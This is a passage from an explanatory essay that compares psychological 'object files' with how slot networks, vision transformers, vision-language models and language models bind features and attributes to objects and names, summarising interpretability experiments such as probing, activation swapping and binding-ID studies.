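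Tran and colleagues train the identity state to describe the object by requiring it to help reconstruct the current frame as well as resemble itself in the next one. When they dropped the reconstruction requirement, the identity states became more consistent, and the index for whole clips of MOVi-C rose from 68.6 to 74.4. But the states' masks fitted the objects much worse, and mean best overlap fell from 28.9 to 19.2.

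This happened because the reward for consistency compares slot 3 in one frame with slot 3 in the next and counts them as the same by definition, whichever object each is on. A slot that jumped to another object could still earn the reward if its identity state changed little. As with Pylyshyn's visual objects, it takes evidence from outside the system to show whether the system has followed one thing in the world.

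### What the human experiments would test

Tran and colleagues did not run the letter task or the tracking task from the human experiments. Their scores measure something else, because most objects in their videos look different from one another. A slot could follow a deer through a forest by matching its appearance. Pylyshyn and Storm used identical crosses to rule out tracking by appearance.

The tracking task would need some changes because a slot network is designed to give every object a slot, whereas a person follows four targets and ignores the other crosses. After the flashing stopped, the network would also have to retain information about which crosses had flashed. To test this, an experimenter could train a linear probe to read "target" from the slots during the flashes, then apply it to the same slots several seconds later. If the crosses came close together, the experimenter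 could also check whether slots, like people, swap one target for another more often than for a non-target.

The letter task would be even more informative. After the A disappears and its empty box slides to the right, the local state in Dual-State Slot Attention soon retains little information about the letter, because the network computes that state from the current video frame. Any remaining information must be mainly in the identity state, but training encourages that state to keep lasting features, and the A appeared only briefly. A person's object file keeps the letter despite its brief appearance. The network does the same number of calculations on every trial, so it has no naming times to compare, but an experimenter could measure how confidently it recognises an A that returns in the same box or in the other one. Higher confidence for the same box would be good evidence that the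 slot holds a record of the object's past.

### Slots and the file tests

Video slots pass the first test in a modest way. Slot 3 remains slot 3 while its contents change because the network computes each version of the slot from the previous one. Two identical objects can also have separate slots. Locatello and colleagues show this even in a still picture of two matching spheres that partly overlap. The two slots must differ in something, such as position, or they would behave as one.

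The second test, that tracking should tie the record to its object, is harder for slots, and they pass it only in part. A slot finds its object by comparing its contents with the new frame, so it can switch to something else that matches well enough. Those contents usually include a recent position, and matching by position is close to what Kahneman and colleagues meant by correspondence. But the comparison also uses appearance, and the slot has no separate pointer to keep it on its object when appearance is misleading.

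They pass the third test because they take in new information at every frame. It is less certain how long they keep it, since Tran and colleagues trained their network on clips of only five or six frames.

The best evidence on the fourth test, whether the items in a file combine without a further premise, comes from another experiment by Locatello and colleagues. They trained a small network to predict an object's size, colour, material and shape from one slot at a time. An answer counted only if all four were right. On scenes with up to ten objects, the network scored 94.3 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that penalises both missed and invented objects. The score fell to 56.0 when the answer also had to give the object's position to within half a unit on a scale from −3 to 3. The slots had therefore joined the right features, although they located the objects less precisely.

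Slot Attention networks sometimes made mistakes that look like Treisman's illusory conjunctions. In one crowded scene, chosen because it was difficult, the network described a small purple sphere as green after two rounds of Slot Attention and as cyan after three, both colours of other objects in the scene. After four rounds, it correctly described the sphere as purple. A single example can't show whether the wrong colours came from the neighbouring objects or the network's predictions were just uncertain.

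Ordinary slots fail the fifth test because the network can't merge or split them. The method of Chatzisavvas and colleagues can merge slots, but only when they overlap in a single picture, and it can't split them.

Slots pass the sixth test, that a file should guide behaviour, because the decoder has to work from them. Chatzisavvas and colleagues also show this with a network that generates pictures from slots. When they removed a slot, the object that slot represented disappeared from the new picture. If the object had been split among several slots, part of it remained until they merged those slots. This is a direct intervention on the record, and it is easy because the designers gave the network a separate vector for each object. In a network without slots, a researcher would first have to find where the information about an object is.

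## Which patches and features belong together in vision transformers

Most large image networks have no slots. Many of them are vision transformers, which treat a picture much as a language model treats a text. DINOv2, a successor to the DINO network that many slot methods rely on, cuts a picture of 518 by 518 pixels into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 37 rows of 37 patches, or 1,369 in total. Each patch gets a running vector, as a token does in a language model. This vector includes information about the patch's position from the start and can draw on every other patch. One extra vector, not tied to any patch, summarizes the whole picture.

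A car might cover 200 patches, and nothing in the design marks them as parts of one car. Only position distinguishes two identical cars. Without position information, matching door patches on the two cars would start with the same vector, produce the same query, key and value, and have the same vector after every layer.

### Comparing two patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict whether two patches lie on the same object. They used photographs in which people had outlined the objects.

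A linear probe is badly suited to this task because it can only compute a weighted sum of the entries in the two vectors. Suppose one entry is 1 on every patch of one car and −1 on every patch of the other.

| Patches | Sum of the two entries | Product of the two entries |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the first car | 2 | 1 |
| Both on the second car | −2 | 1 |
| One on each car | 0 | −1 |

No single threshold on the sum separates the first two rows from the third, but the sign of the product does. The main probe therefore multiplies entries of one patch's vector, x, by entries of the other's, y, and gives each product a learned weight:

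score = sum of w(m, n) × x(m) × y(n) over all entries m and n, plus a constant.

Attention also multiplies entries when it matches a query with a key, so the network could use information in this form directly. From the middle layers on, this quadratic probe did better than a linear one. It also did better than a probe that sorted each patch into a class, such as "car" or "chair", and then compared the classes. The vectors therefore seem to distinguish individual objects as well as kinds of object.

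Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The last column below gives the share of this baseline's errors that the trained probe avoided.

| Network | What it learned to do | Best accuracy | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Describe different views of one picture alike | 86.7% | 51% |
| DINOv2-Base | The same | 87.5% | 54% |
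| DINOv2-Large | The same | 90.2% | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | The same | 88.8% | 59% |
| Supervised | Name the main object in a picture | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

The last three networks are also large vision transformers, so the design alone doesn't produce the signal. Li and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 does best because two views of one picture usually contain the same objects, which makes features of whole objects useful for matching the views. But the networks also learned from different pictures, so the training task may not fully explain the difference.

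A harder test used a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike, such as the red parts of the cars and the boat. In the middle layers, it grouped patches that belonged to the same car. In the later layers, it increasingly treated all the cars as one object. The patches' positions also became harder to decode there, which fits the argument that only position can distinguish identical cars.

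### What happens when the signal is shuffled

In layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues then took the part of each patch's vector that their probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches, so that a patch of dog might receive the part from a patch of grass. They trained new readouts on the altered vectors for two tasks, labelling each region by the kind of thing it showed and outlining individual objects. They scored both tasks by how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones.

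| Measure | Unchanged | Half shuffled | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling kinds of thing | 44.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Outlining individual objects | 35.1 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| Error on DINOv2's own training task | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

When they instead gave every patch the average of this part over its true object, the score for outlining objects rose to 37.0.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish a causal relationship between binding and performance on such tasks. They also assume that their probe cleanly separates binding from the other features of a patch. If the shuffled part also contained information about what kind of thing the patch showed, shuffling it would hurt performance even if binding played no role. This is a real possibility, because shuffling made the network worse at labelling kinds of thing. The evidence that the signal guides attention is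 a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.20 between the probe's scores and the attention weights. The experiment shows that the network needs some information in that part of the vector, but that information may not be about binding.

### Patches that are far apart

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well overall even if it is poor at linking distant ones. In an unreviewed preprint, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) measured how the probe's score for patches on the same object changes with the distance between them. These are the results for DINOv3, the next network in the series.

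| Distance in patches | Objects covering 32 to 64 patches | Objects covering more than 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The scores fall in nearly the same way for both sizes. The probe correctly linked 97.5 per cent of pairs on the smallest objects but 61.6 per cent on the largest, mainly because larger objects contain more distant pairs.

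Singal describes the decline by

score = a × exp(−d / λ) + c,

where d is the distance, λ determines how quickly the score falls, and c is the floor at which it levels off. On a second set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The part that depends on distance therefore shrinks to 37 per cent of its starting value over 5.5 patches and to about 7 per cent over 15. CLIP gave similar values, while MAE had too weak a signal to measure.

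Singal interprets the signal as mostly local coherence, which links a patch to its neighbourhood, plus a weaker part that depends on the object's class and not on distance. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling two objects apart when they belonged to the same class. A simple comparison of vector similarity gave a gap of only 5 or 6 points, so general likeness between the patches does not explain all of the confusion.

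Some of the decline in score with distance may come from the probe rather than the network. Distant patches are less likely to belong to the same object, so a probe that can decode position from the vectors could learn to give them lower scores. Singal found the decline with three kinds of probe, but all three could have learned it this way. Training on pairs matched for distance would be a better check. The floor near 0.5 is also hard to interpret by itself. The probes were trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so they would be expected to score a pair near 0.5 if its vectors contained no information about whether the patches shared an object. The floor has to be compared with the score for equally distant patches on different objects.

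Locality alone can't explain how Li and colleagues' probe groups patches. In one photograph of overlapping deer, the probe linked separate visible parts of the same deer and kept them apart from the deer in front.

### From patches to colours and shapes

A network might group the patches of each object correctly without registering that one object is a red circle and the other a blue square. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish grouping patches from binding features. They measure feature binding by how much a network's vectors reduce the uncertainty about which combinations of features are present:

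binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at the vectors, Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely possibilities.

Suppose every picture contains two objects, and these four pictures are equally likely:

- a red circle and a blue square
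- a blue circle and a red square
- a green circle and a yellow square
- a yellow circle and a green square.

Identifying one of four pictures takes two yes-or-no answers, so H(O) is 2 bits. Knowing that the colours are red and blue removes one bit but leaves open which colour goes with which shape. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculate a stricter measure, which subtracts the information the vectors contain about the features alone.

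| What the vectors reveal | Uncertainty left | Binding information | Beyond the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The colours and shapes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The same, plus the right pairing with 90% confidence | 0.47 bits | 1.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Everything | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The 0.47 in the third row is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1. The stricter measure is useful because, as the second row shows, a network that could not pair colours with shapes would still get half the available binding information on the first measure.

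For a real network, we have to estimate the remaining uncertainty with a trained probe. A poor probe overestimates it, so the first measure tends to underestimate how much information the vectors contain.

Huang and colleagues tested DINOv2-Large on pictures with 18 coloured shapes each, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. The test had about a trillion possible sets of objects, or 39.9 bits.

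| Vectors and probe | Binding information | Beyond the features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear probe | 5.7 bits (14%) | 0.3 bits (1%) |
| Summary vector, neural network as probe | 19.4 bits (49%) | 13.9 bits (42%) |
| All patch vectors, attention probe | 36.8 bits (92%) | 31.0 bits (94%) |

The summary vector thus loses more than half the information about which colour goes with which shape, while the patch vectors keep nearly all of it. The patch result may be less impressive than it sounds, because the shapes in these pictures didn't overlap, so a patch vector could describe the colour and shape of the one object there. The attention probe almost always put its greatest weight on a patch of the queried object. Much of the separation between objects therefore comes from the separation between patches.

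Binding became harder when solid objects hid parts of one another. With a high camera, the summary vector and the average of the patch vectors together contained 58.7 per cent of the information beyond the features. With a low camera, which made the objects overlap more, they contained 45.0 per cent. Singal, however, found that partly hidden objects were no harder to group after accounting for their size. These findings are compatible because a network can represent that two patches belong together without representing the object's shape. Averaging the patch vectors also discards much of the information that distinguishes objects.

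### Crowded pictures

A vision-language model usually passes all the patch vectors from an image network to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. If the patch vectors contain nearly all the binding information, one might expect such a model to make few binding errors.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on search tasks like Treisman's. The models always detected a green circle among red ones, even with 50 objects in the picture. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects and did much worse as the number of objects grew.

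The number of objects can't explain this difference, because it was the same in both tasks. The models also counted more accurately when every object had its own colour and shape than when all the objects were identical. In a third task, they had to describe every object in a picture. They made more errors when the picture had more sets of three objects in which one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up the features of these three objects may report a yellow X, much as Treisman's observers reported letters in the wrong colours.

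### An index made of places

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for the cause inside one smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the last. It did this in three stages:

1. In the early layers, the model matched the words of the caption to shapes in the picture and recorded where those shapes were.
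2. In layers 18 to 21, it worked out the position of the shape that the caption had left out.
3. In layers 21 to 27, it used that position to retrieve the shape's features from the picture.

Assouel and colleagues call positions used this way position IDs, by analogy with the binding IDs that link names to attributes in text.

To test whether the model used a shape's place to find its colour, Assouel and colleagues averaged the difference between the keys at two places over many pictures. The colours and shapes varied from picture to picture, so the average mainly preserved the difference in place. They then added this difference to the keys at the first place and subtracted it from the keys at the second. When they changed the keys in layers 21 to 28 and asked for the colour of the shape at the first place, the model gave the colour of the other shape in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. It did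 so far less often when they changed only the earlier layers. The model therefore seems to use a shape's place to find its colour.

The position IDs were less distinct in pictures where many objects shared features. On grids of 16 shapes, the model correctly described the missing one 79 per cent of the time when the shapes' features varied, but only 59 per cent when the shapes shared features. For the shared-feature pictures, Assouel and colleagues replaced the model's vector for the missing shape's position with an average from the varied pictures. Accuracy rose to 70 per cent, so the less distinct position IDs seem to cause about half of the difference, though it is unknown what makes them less distinct.

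Assouel and colleagues compare position IDs to Pylyshyn's visual indexes because neither depends on an object's colour or shape. But a position ID represents the object's location, whereas Pylyshyn introduced indexes to follow objects without recording their locations. In a still picture, following an object and following its location give the same result. If two shapes swapped places in a video, a position ID that stayed at its original location would end up on the wrong shape.

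### One object at a time

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied a remedy for vision-language models in which the model writes down the coordinates of each object before answering. This is much like the tube that the patient RM looked through.

A model called Molmo learned to attend to each object as it wrote that object's coordinates, although its training rewarded only the text. Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the list. Molmo wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they inserted the pattern for an earlier object, Molmo pointed to that object again but then returned to where it had been, so it must have kept some record of its place in the list.

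Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, one to answer directly and one to point before answering. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly. With several targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version still performed well. In a counting task where the training pictures had at most ten objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero on larger numbers, while the pointing version continued to count well. The direct version had apparently learned regularities in the training pictures rather than how to search or count.

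This remedy relies on a list of locations. Pylyshyn and Storm designed their tracking experiment so that this strategy would fail, but it works here because nothing moves while the model generates text.

Researchers still report binding errors. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in the open-weight Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families describe objects that aren't there and fail to pick out the right object among similar ones. But these are not the leading commercial models of 2026, and the models that Haputhanthri and colleagues studied date from before that year. The 2024 results for GPT-4o are a poor guide to what its successors can do.

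### Why a pair is not a record

The same-object signal compares two patches at a time, so its judgements about different pairs can be inconsistent. In an image of a long train, the probe might classify the engine and the middle carriage as the same object, and the middle and last carriages as the same object, but the engine and the last carriage as different objects. If the scores fall with distance, as Singal reports, this should happen often. It can't happen within an object file, because everything in the file is assigned to the same object.

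The patches of an object might instead share a tag, which would be closer to an object file. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this in a picture of four identical cars. They took the vector of each patch on the other three cars and subtracted the vector of the matching patch on the first car. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the three cars. However, each car's patches are all the same distance and direction from their counterparts on the first car, so position information alone could produce such clusters.

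| Test | Same-object signal | Position IDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record distinct from contents | In part: it separates identical cars in the middle layers, but gives neither a record of its own | Yes, within one picture |
| 2. Tied to its object by tracking | Not tested | Not tested: the tie is to a place |
| 3. Gathers and revises information | No evidence | No evidence |
| 4. Items combine without an identity premise | Not by itself: it says which patches go together, not which features | Yes, though less reliably when objects share features |
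| 5. Merges and splits | No evidence | No evidence |
| 6. Guides behaviour | Suggestive: shuffling it does damage, but perhaps for other reasons | Yes: changing them changes the answer |

Position IDs pass the fourth test because the model can start from a shape, find its position and read off the colour there, without a separate premise that the shape and the colour belong to the same object. The second and third tests would need a video in which the model had to keep information about an object after it left the place where it first appeared.

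## How language models link a name to its attributes

A language model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" can answer "Who loves pie?" with "Ann". The facts are new, so the model can't have learned the link between "Ann" and "pie" in training, and the link must be in the vectors it computes while it reads. In the example of the red circle and the blue square, attention found the right colour only because the key at "red" already marked the circle. Researchers now know a good deal about what does this marking in trained models, at least for short texts whose facts stay fixed.

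### A tag on both words of a pair

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave the model LLaMA-30b texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city Alice or Bob lives in, so the model had to find the right country before it could name the capital. They hypothesize that the model marks each name and its country with the same tag, which they call a binding ID, and uses a different tag for each pair. They also hypothesize that it answers by finding the country whose tag matches that of the person in the question.

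For pair number k, the hypothesis says that

vector at the name = f(name) + b(k)

vector at the attribute = g(attribute) + c(k).

The parts f(name) and g(attribute) depend only on the words, while b(k) and c(k) depend only on the pair's number, k. The two forms of the tag can differ, as long as the model can match b(1) with c(1) and b(2) with c(2).

If this is right, it should be possible to replace a country without disturbing the link. Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on a second text about other people in other countries, then replaced the vector at "France" with the vector from the second text's first country. The model now linked Alice to the new country and still linked Bob to Thailand. When they also replaced Alice's vector, the model answered a question about the new person with the new country, but gave roughly equal probabilities to all the countries when asked about Alice.

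Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the model uses position to link names to countries, for instance by choosing the country closest after the name. LLaMA applies position information in each layer, when it compares queries with keys, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two countries until they had swapped. A model that relied on position would then have linked Alice to Thailand. LLaMA's answers hardly changed, and moving the names had even less effect. Moving a country later did make it somewhat more likely as an answer, but for both people.

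This shows that the model finds the country by its tag, but word order could still have determined which tag each word got. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant can hand out numbered tickets in order of arrival, then find each coat by its ticket even after the coats have been moved.

The most direct test is to change the tags without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt isolated the difference between the tags by subtracting the average vector at the first country from the average at the second over 500 texts, much as Assouel and colleagues did with places in a picture. In this invented example, the first two numbers of each vector stand for the country and the third is the tag.

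| Country | Original vector | Tags exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| France | (5, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 2) |
| Thailand | (0, 5, 2) | (0, 5, 1) |

The difference between the tags is (0, 0, 1). Adding it at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" swaps the two countries' tags, so France gets the tag that goes with Bob. When Feng and Steinhardt did this in LLaMA, accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because the model gave each person the other's city. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect. Swapping both the names' tags and the countries' tags restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

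Exchanging the tags also affected further reasoning. In a harder task, the question also included which colour the person in each city likes, such as tan for the person living in Paris. The model had to work out which colour Elizabeth likes from the fact that she lives in the capital of France. The larger LLaMA-65b answered correctly 73 to 79 per cent of the time, but only 24 to 28 per cent after the tags were exchanged.

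Tags from one kind of text work in another. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's tags with others calculated from different tasks. Accuracy on the capitals was 80 per cent with tags from sentences about favourite foods and 71 per cent with tags from sentences about coloured shapes. The task's own tags gave 88 per cent, and random vectors gave 31 per cent, about the same as guessing. The model therefore seems to use a common set of tags for different tasks, though not an unlimited one. When two pairs had nearly the same tag, a slightly smaller LLaMA could not tell them apart.

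Feng and Steinhardt found that another model, Tulu-13b, linked items directly, without an abstract tag, in a multiple-choice task. The texts first paired letters with options, such as "C" with "Negative", and then asked for the letter that fitted a film review. The model stored the letter itself in the vector at the end of the option.

### What the tags count

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, asked what the tags encode. They gave Llama2-7B texts that put seven objects in seven boxes, then had it complete a sentence about one box. They collected the vectors at that box's name and looked for the directions in which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text had mentioned them. They call this information an ordering ID.

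They then moved the vector for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one text, the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order, and the question was about the box with the coffee.

| Steps added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in that position | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

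If each place in the order covers a range of points on the line, a step of fixed size can fall short of the next range, which could explain the one wrong answer. Over 1,000 texts, the most common answer after three steps was the correct one, the fourth object.

The value along the direction was closely related to the order of the boxes and almost unrelated to the length of filler added at the start, such as "I will find out that". The filler pushed all the boxes further along without changing their order, so the direction doesn't simply record how many words came before.

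Dai and colleagues also found the numbers when they rewrote the texts so that nothing linked the objects to the boxes. The new texts said only that the coffee and Box Z were scattered around, that the stone was here and Box M there, and so on. The first object and the first box still matched in the order direction nearly as well as before. The model can therefore use a shared number to link two words, but a shared number alone does not mean that the text links them.

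When each sentence in a list names one person, the second name belongs to the second fact, so the model could be numbering either names or facts. Zhou (2026) separated these possibilities in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* with sentences such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. At the end of a question about her, the model's vector was closer to the typical vector for questions about second facts than to the one for third facts in 96 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

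Zhou also tested whether these numbers carry over to new texts. If they do, taking the difference between a model's representations of questions about the first and second facts, averaged over many texts, and adding it to a question about the first fact should make the model read the second instead. Zhou added such differences to questions about new lists of four facts, with new names, foods and verbs. Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer from the intended fact 84 per cent of the time, Gemma-3-4B 54 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 36 per cent, while random directions almost never worked. Llama's result is too low to suggest that the model uses only order.

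### One story, two lookbacks

These experiments show that the tags matter, but they don't show how the model uses a tag at one word to retrieve another word. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories about two people in a restaurant. In a simplified version, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

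The basic operation, called a lookback, starts with the source, a piece of information at an earlier word. The model makes two copies of the source. One copy, the address, sits beside some stored information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later word where the model may need the payload. Attention computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address. Because the query and key match, attention brings the payload to the later word.

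The model needs two lookbacks to answer the question about Carla.

| Part | Finding which drink | Finding the word for it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Second person" at "Carla", "second container" at "cup" | "Second drink" |
| Address | Copies of both at "coffee" | "Second drink" at "coffee" |
| Pointer | Copies of both at the end of the question | "Second drink" at the end of the question |
| Payload | "Second drink" | The word "coffee" |

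The model could have fetched "coffee" directly, without the first lookback. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it takes the extra step because it processes the story before the question is available. It can store addresses beside information that might be useful, then retrieve that information when a question arrives.

One experiment changes only the pointer in the second lookback. The researchers wrote a second story with the same people and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks. In this story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the pointer for the question about Carla should mean "first drink". They took the model's vector at the end of that question and put it at the end of the question about the original story.

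The model would output "tea" if that vector contained the answer, or "coffee" if the swap had no effect. In layers 34 to 52, the swap instead produced "beer", which was the answer in neither run. The model had followed the pointer "first drink" back to the original story, where the first drink was beer. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea", because by then the model had retrieved the word itself. Prakash and colleagues saw both effects consistently across 80 pairs of stories. They had chosen stories that the model answered correctly, so the figures describe how it reaches correct answers and don't measure its accuracy.

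A second experiment tested the addresses using two stories that contained the same two sentences in opposite orders. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at "beer" with the vector at "beer" from the other story, where it was the second drink, and did the same at "coffee". Doing this in layers 33 to 38 changed the model's answer about Carla from "coffee" to "beer", because "beer" now carried the address that her pointer matched.

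The model seems to use a third lookback when the story states whether one person can see what the other does. If Bob can watch Carla, the model outputs that he believes the cup contains coffee. Otherwise, it outputs "unknown". Information about who can see whom seems to reach the question between layers 24 and 31. Exactly what information the model brings forward is less clear than in the other two lookbacks.

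### Position, name and pointer

With only two people, everyone is either first or last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this makes order look more reliable than it is. They used lists of up to 20 groups of words and compared three kinds of information that a model might use to find its answer:

- *positional*: the number of the group in the list
- *lexical*: the word in the question, such as the name "Ann"
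- *reflexive*: a pointer to the particular word that is the answer.

"Reflexive" here means that the pointer leads from a word back to that same word, not that the model represents itself.

A model that reads from left to right sometimes needs the reflexive kind. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can take in information from "Tim", but not the other way round. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can look for a word that carries a mark for Tim, and it will find "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", it can't look for a name that carries a mark for tea, because "Tim" came too early to receive one. Instead, "Tim" can pass a pointer to itself forward to "tea", where the model can find the pointer and follow it back to "Tim".

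To separate the three, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of texts in which each kind of information leads to a different answer.

| Text | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim | tea |
| Other | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann | pie |

They took the vector at the end of the other text, just before the model retrieved its answer, and inserted it into the original text. If the vector encoded "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encoded "Ann's food", the model should answer "ale", and if it pointed to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the model used none of these, it should still answer "tea".

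The second-to-last prediction has an obvious weakness, since the vector might contain the answer "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the other text with "cod", a word absent from the original. At the same layer, the model did not answer "cod", as one would expect if the pointer had nothing to lead to. One layer later it did answer "cod", so it was able to give a word missing from the original text.

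In lists of 20 groups, positional information controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers for groups in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the positional information was only approximate. Zhou found a similar pattern in the geometry of the vectors, where the numbers for later facts are crowded together. For groups in the middle, models relied more on the name in the question or on the pointer, depending mainly on whether the answer came last or first in its group.

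Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten tasks.

They then combined the three kinds of information in a formula that predicts the model's preference for each group i:

score(i) = position(i) + name(i) + pointer(i).

The first term is a bell curve centred on the target number, and it is wider when that number is near the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms is zero except at the one group that the name or the pointer identifies.

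The blurred position signal only slightly favours the right group over its neighbours, but combining it with a sharp second signal is enough to identify that group. As an invented example, suppose the model is looking for group 10 and the position terms for groups 9, 10 and 11 are 1.8, 2.0 and 1.8. If these were the only candidates, group 10 would have a probability of exp(2.0) / (exp(1.8) + exp(2.0) + exp(1.8)) = 0.38. If the name adds 3 to group 10's term, its probability rises to 0.92. Normally all the signals agree, and only the experimenters' swaps make them conflict.

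For one small model, gemma-2-2b-it, on a task about musicians, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's actual probabilities. The paper's summary reports this score as "95% agreement", but it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95 per cent of answers. A formula that used only position, without blurring, scored 0.44, which was worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

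Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups and found that the name had less influence as the filler grew. With 10,000 tokens (words and word parts) of filler, almost no information about position remained for the first half of the list, except for the very first group. They suggest this may help explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of long texts.

### How a network learns to follow variables

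Researchers examined all of these models only after training. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tracked a transformer with 37.8 million parameters as it learned a similar skill from scratch. The model read 17-line programs and had to give the value of one variable. For example, if a program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. These chains of assignments had up to four steps, and other chains in the same program served as distractors.

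| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 800 | About 12% | Guesses a digit |
| 2 | 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Often gives the number on the first or second line |
| 3 | 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

The shortcut in the second phase worked well because longer chains tended to start near the top of the programs. Anyone who looked only at accuracy might have thought the network had partly learned to follow variables.

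Wu and colleagues then changed the number at the start of the chain and swapped in the resulting vectors one place at a time. In the trained network, the number moved from the "8" to the "b" in the next line of the chain, then to the "q", and finally to the question. Each step happened in a slightly later layer than the one before. The network used one attention operation in two different steps, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a separate method for each chain length. Wu and colleagues also found separate parts of the vectors for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as predicted in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name part did so in 87 per cent.

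The trained network still used its old shortcut when the answer was on the first line. It had also learned the general method, which it used to override the shortcut where necessary. A network can therefore answer two similar questions correctly by quite different methods, and researchers who test only one kind of question could easily miss this.

Zhou found that a full-sized language model, OLMo-2-7B, also changed its method during training. Early in training, its vectors for questions seemed to depend on which person the question named. By 42 billion training tokens, they depended on the order of the facts, although the model could not yet answer reliably.

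Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that varied training data mattered more than attention in getting transformers to learn such tags, even though attention is well suited to matching them. Their small networks saw a pattern of three arbitrary words, either ABA or ABB, and had to complete a new pattern in the same way. Li and Webb measured how often exchanging the internal marks for A and B made a network follow the other rule. Soon after the networks had learned the task, this almost never happened if the vocabulary had only 100 words, although the networks gave the right answers. With 500 words or more, it happened nearly every time. Training on ten rules instead of two, or training for much longer, had an effect similar to that of a larger vocabulary, even with only 100 words.

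In a further task that linked names to attributes, whether binding IDs appeared again depended on how varied the data were. Li and Webb also found a sign of binding IDs in simpler networks without attention. These networks can't perform a lookback as Prakash and colleagues describe it, so they must use binding IDs in some other way. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, but the results make it less likely that binding IDs are just a by-product of how transformers work.

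### Numbered facts and files on people

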